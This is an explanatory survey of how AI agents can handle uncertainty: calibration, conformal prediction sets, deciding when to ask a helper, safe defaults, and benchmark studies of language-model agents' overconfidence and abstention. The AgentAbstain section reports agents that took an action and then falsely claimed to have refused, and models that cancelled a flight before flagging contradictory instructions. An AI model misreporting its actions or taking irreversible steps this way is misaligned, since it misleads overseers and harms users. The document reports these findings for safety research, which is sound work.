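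The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. Simeone warns that the result depends on the arbitrary choice of bins. Suppose half of a predictor's forecasts are 0.6, for events that happen 80% of the time, and half are 0.8, for events that happen 60% of the time. With one bin, the mean forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.7, so the error is zero. With a separate bin for each forecast value, the error is 0.2. Simeone describes alternatives that avoid bins by plotting the cumulative difference between forecasts and outcomes.

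### Prediction sets and value-at-risk

A cautious agent can use a set of states instead of a probability for each one. A prediction set C contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, given the observation. The agent then applies maximin to the states in that set:

choose the a with the highest min_{s ∈ C} U(a, s)

Simeone proves that this secures a value-at-risk, which is the highest utility an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. The true state is in C with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it is, the agent gets at least the chosen action's lowest utility across the states in C.

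Suppose a driver must choose a speed without knowing the condition of the road.

| Speed | Dry (probability 0.80) | Wet (0.15) | Icy (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −5 | −100 |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | −20 |
| Slow | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With α = 0.20, the set can contain only the dry road, and the driver goes fast and secures 10. With α = 0.05, it must also include the wet road, and the driver goes at medium speed and secures 4. With α = 0.01, it must include ice, and the driver goes slowly and secures 2. A set that is larger than necessary gives a valid but weaker guarantee. Simeone also proves that with the best choice of set, this rule finds the action with the highest value-at-risk.

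The guarantee limits how often the agent gets less than m, but not how much less. With α = 0.05, the driver would still choose medium speed even if driving at that speed on ice lost 2,000. The rule can also accept a risk that maximizing expected utility would reject. In the first section, A went as predicted with probability 0.9025 and had an expected utility of −0.725. With α = 0.10, the set can leave out failure, so the agent takes A. Conditional value-at-risk, described in the previous section, does account for the size of the losses.

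### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds such sets from data, without assuming that the predictor is accurate. The designers set aside, say, 99 cases whose true states they know. They score each one, for example as 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the true state. For 90% coverage, they use the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new observation includes every state with a predicted probability of at least 0.15.

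If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the cut-off at least 90% of the time. A worse predictor produces larger sets, but the coverage stays the same.

However, this coverage is an average over all observations, while the proof above needs coverage for each one. Suppose nine cases in ten are common and the sets cover 98% of them, but cover only 18% of the rare ones. The average is

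0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90

as promised, yet the set leaves out the true state in 82% of rare cases. An agent that prepares for the worst state in the set then has little protection. Designers can use a separate cut-off for rare cases if they can identify them in advance and have enough examples. Ninety per cent coverage takes at least nine examples, and 99% coverage takes at least 99. With fewer, the set has to include every state.

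### When to ask for help

Asking for help is one more action, so the agent can compare it with the rest. Let H be the expected utility if a helper makes the decision and c the cost of asking. The agent should act alone only if

max_a EU(a) > H − c

Suppose a helper can tell whether A will work, and chooses A if it will and B if it won't. If p is the probability that A works, H is 10p + 2(1 − p). The next table uses c = 3.

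| Probability that A works | Best action alone | Its value | Value of asking, less the cost | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | A | 8.9 | 6.9 | Take A |
| 0.95 | A | 4.5 | 6.6 | Ask |
| 0.9025 | B | 2 | 6.2 | Ask |
| 0.5 | B | 2 | 3 | Ask |
| 0.3 | B | 2 | 1.4 | Take B |

The agent should ask when p is between 0.375 and about 0.971. When p is 0.3, A is so unlikely to work that the agent does better to take B without asking, so low confidence in A is not by itself a reason to ask.

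At p = 0.9025, a helper who judges correctly only 90% of the time lowers H from 9.2 to 7.5, but asking is still worthwhile. A helper who has only the agent's evidence and reasons no better adds nothing. Deciding whether to ask is like the earlier problem of deciding whether to take another sensor reading, except that a helper can also make the decision. Simeone mentions that an agent that abstains can be scored with a fixed penalty or with the utility of what the helper does. The rule above uses the second method, so it takes the helper's quality into account.

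The rule also fails if the agent is overconfident. If it believes that p is 0.99 when p is really 0.9025, it takes A without asking and loses 0.725 on average, whereas asking would have gained it 6.2.

When no helper is available in time, the agent needs a safe default d. For Simeone, a safe action has a utility guarantee that holds in every state compatible with the observation:

U(d, s) ≥ u_min for every such s

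The guarantee that a default action is safe cannot depend on the agent's belief, because the agent needs the default most when that belief may be wrong. Doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a car that stops in a traffic lane when its camera fails may be hit from behind. The default must also still be available when the agent needs it. If an agent cancels a flight and then finds no replacement, stopping won't restore the original booking. An agent should therefore look for reasons to stop before it takes a step it cannot undo.

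### States unlike any in training

Calibration and conformal coverage both depend on new cases resembling the ones used to check them. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits has to divide its probability among ten digits even when it is given a picture of a boot, so its confidence in that case doesn't indicate whether it is right.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent can learn to be careful in such cases without being told which action is safe. The agent learned from 60,000 images of digits. It received a reward of 1 for naming a digit correctly and 0 for naming it incorrectly, while an eleventh action, "help", always gave a reward of 0.25. The researchers then showed it images of clothes or letters. An agent that followed a single network's reward estimates chose help for less than 2% of the clothes.

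The cautious agent trains an ensemble of networks, whose predictions tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images. It repeatedly draws N networks, finds the k that predict the lowest reward for its current policy, and updates the policy to increase the average reward predicted by those k. With k = 1 and N = 20, it plans for roughly the worst 5% of its models. The table shows how often this version chose help.

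| Images | Policy prepared for all images together | Policy prepared for one image at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | At most 6% | 68% |

Preparing for one image at a time works better because the agent can then use the models that are most pessimistic about that image, rather than those that are worst on average over the whole collection. In the second column, the letters it still named, such as o and s, look like digits. On familiar digits it chose help less than 2% of the time, and all the policies tested were between 96.9% and 99.4% accurate.

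In a second task, the cautious actions were less obvious. Answering with digit a earned a + 1 if correct and lost (a + 2)/9 if wrong. On an unfamiliar image, answering 0 therefore risked losing 0.22 and answering 9 risked losing 1.22, and the cautious agents chose lower digits on average. When the experimenters added a help action that was useful only if a signal was on, these agents used it often with the signal on and never with it off. Detecting unfamiliar images would not have been enough in this task, because no single action was always the safe one.

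The agent also needed enough training data to become cautious. With 1% of the digit images and some noise in the rewards, planning for worse models did not make the agent ask for help more often, because the ensemble had not yet learned that asking reliably gave a reward of 0.25. With 10% of the images, the link between pessimism and asking for help was stronger than with all of them.

The last task was a simple driving game in which obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but later appeared on the road too. Ordinary policies drove at nearly full speed, as they had learned to do. More pessimistic policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. The method has so far worked only on small problems, and it assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead and is unsure only of the rewards.

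### Agents that defer to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealised agent for worlds where nobody can list the dangers in advance. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and selects the most probable ones, in order, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value across the selected models. If three models have probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, an agent with β = 0.95 ignores the third, and one with β = 0.99 includes it.

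At each step the agent may let a mentor choose the action. To decide, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and computes the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero. This resembles the earlier rule for asking, with the random amount in place of c.

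Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause any event E that has never happened before, unless the mentor picks the action that causes it. The probability that this holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w)

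Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model. The proof uses a twin model that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Because no data can distinguish the two before E happens, the twin stays in the agent's set if β is high enough, and causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. The constant c_E is the agent's initial belief in the twin divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c_E = 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99995.

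The designers do not have to describe E or even recognise it, but the guarantee covers welcome new events as well as disasters. The agent can also do more than imitate its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. The results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The performance results hold only in the limit, and the agent would take too much computation to build unless its models were very simple.

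### Avoiding catastrophe with few questions

Most learning theory requires only that an agent's average loss per step approach zero, which is too weak when one mistake can't be undone. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 on each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore measures the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

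The first result is that asking rarely is not safe in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approaches zero, there are worlds in which the agent's regret approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In the proof, the possible situations fall into many sections, and learning the right action in one section does not help the agent find it in another. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

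A good result is possible under two further assumptions. First, what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with any extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. Second, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take.

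If n numbers describe each situation, the regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the share of steps with a question therefore approach zero, but slowly, as the next table shows. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the bounds scale.

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in a million steps | Increase in T needed to halve the regret bound |
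|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 8 times |
| 2 | 250,000 | 32 times |
| 10 | 720,000 | 2 million times |

These are worst-case limits, so an agent may need fewer questions in practice. The comparison with the mentor is also reassuring only to the extent that the mentor is safe.

In this model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which the agent must also earn reward and some actions cannot be undone. Its algorithm again uses a mentor and similarity between states. The regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of time steps T, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

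### How well language-model agents judge their chances

A language-model agent carries out a task by having a language model choose each step, such as editing a file or running a program. It can also estimate its chance of success, which the rule for asking requires. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks. For each of three models, one agent did the work, and other agents using the same model estimated its chance of success at different stages. The table gives the averages.

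| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate three-quarters through | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Estimates made after the work were higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although the agents had less information then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell during the work, but by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

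Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions equally, so it didn't help tell them apart, and simple rescaling produced much better calibration. But rescaled estimates that hardly separate successes from failures are close to predicting the overall success rate for every task. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failures, though this difference could be due to chance. With only 100 tasks, and 22 successes for Gemini, the results clearly show overconfidence but are too few to compare the methods reliably.

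Agreement between models was not a reliable sign that a prediction was right either. Before starting the tasks, all three models predicted the same result on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. The gaps were larger on the harder set because the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates did.

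Training can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that earned rewards for stating a confidence that matched the outcome. It learned to predict earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at them, but it did not learn to recognise which of its attempts at a given task would fail. An estimate like this can help in deciding whether to hand over a task at the start, but is less useful for noticing halfway through that something has gone wrong. The positive results come from two text-based game environments, and a test on a shopping task was inconclusive.

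Another approach adds a separate, simple model that predicts success from the record of the agent's steps. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) report in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that this improved both calibration and the separation of successes from failures on eight benchmarks.

### Whether language-model agents stop when they should

An agent with poor estimates might still notice that it should not act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differed in one detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that disagreed. The agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%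 on average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. On average, the models got 67% of pairs correct when they lacked a tool, which was their best result, and 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted, which was their worst. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received it in a tool's output.

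The agents were barely more likely to refuse when a task would change something, such as by sending an email (63%), than when it only asked for information (62%). Under the rule for asking, an agent should stop more readily when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the cases where agents should have abstained, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and used another language model to judge the replies, so small differences between models mean little.

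Models have become more likely to ask clarifying questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measured how often chat assistants asked for clarification when they should. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored below 10%, but four of the newest at the time scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. The benchmark tested single conversations, not tasks with many steps.

### The cost of asking too often

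An agent that asks about everything leaves all the decisions to its helper. It may also be less safe, because someone who receives hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Designers can partly address this by counting the interruption in c. In the earlier example, raising c from 3 to 7 narrows the range in which the agent should ask from 0.375–0.971 to 0.875–0.931.

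Better forecasts also reduce the number of requests. In the example with easy and hard situations, an agent that knows only the base rate of 0.93 should ask every time if c is 3, and it earns an average of 6.4. An agent with the informative predictor asks only in hard situations, so it sends half as many requests and earns an average of 7.4.

Tests and training can discourage unnecessary questions directly. AgentAbstain gives no credit for constant refusal, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both asking too much and failing to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given only instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained a model with two rewards, one for asking only when a query was ambiguous and one for questions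 whose answers made the correct response more likely. On three question-answering benchmarks, it did better than the strongest earlier method, which used a larger model.

The objection is harder to answer when an agent is new to its surroundings. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Plaut and colleagues' algorithm ask less often over time, but a user may have to answer a great many questions first. Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result also shows that no method can be safe and ask few questions in every world. If what the agent learns in one situation doesn't help it in the next, it must keep asking, take its safe default action or accept the risk.
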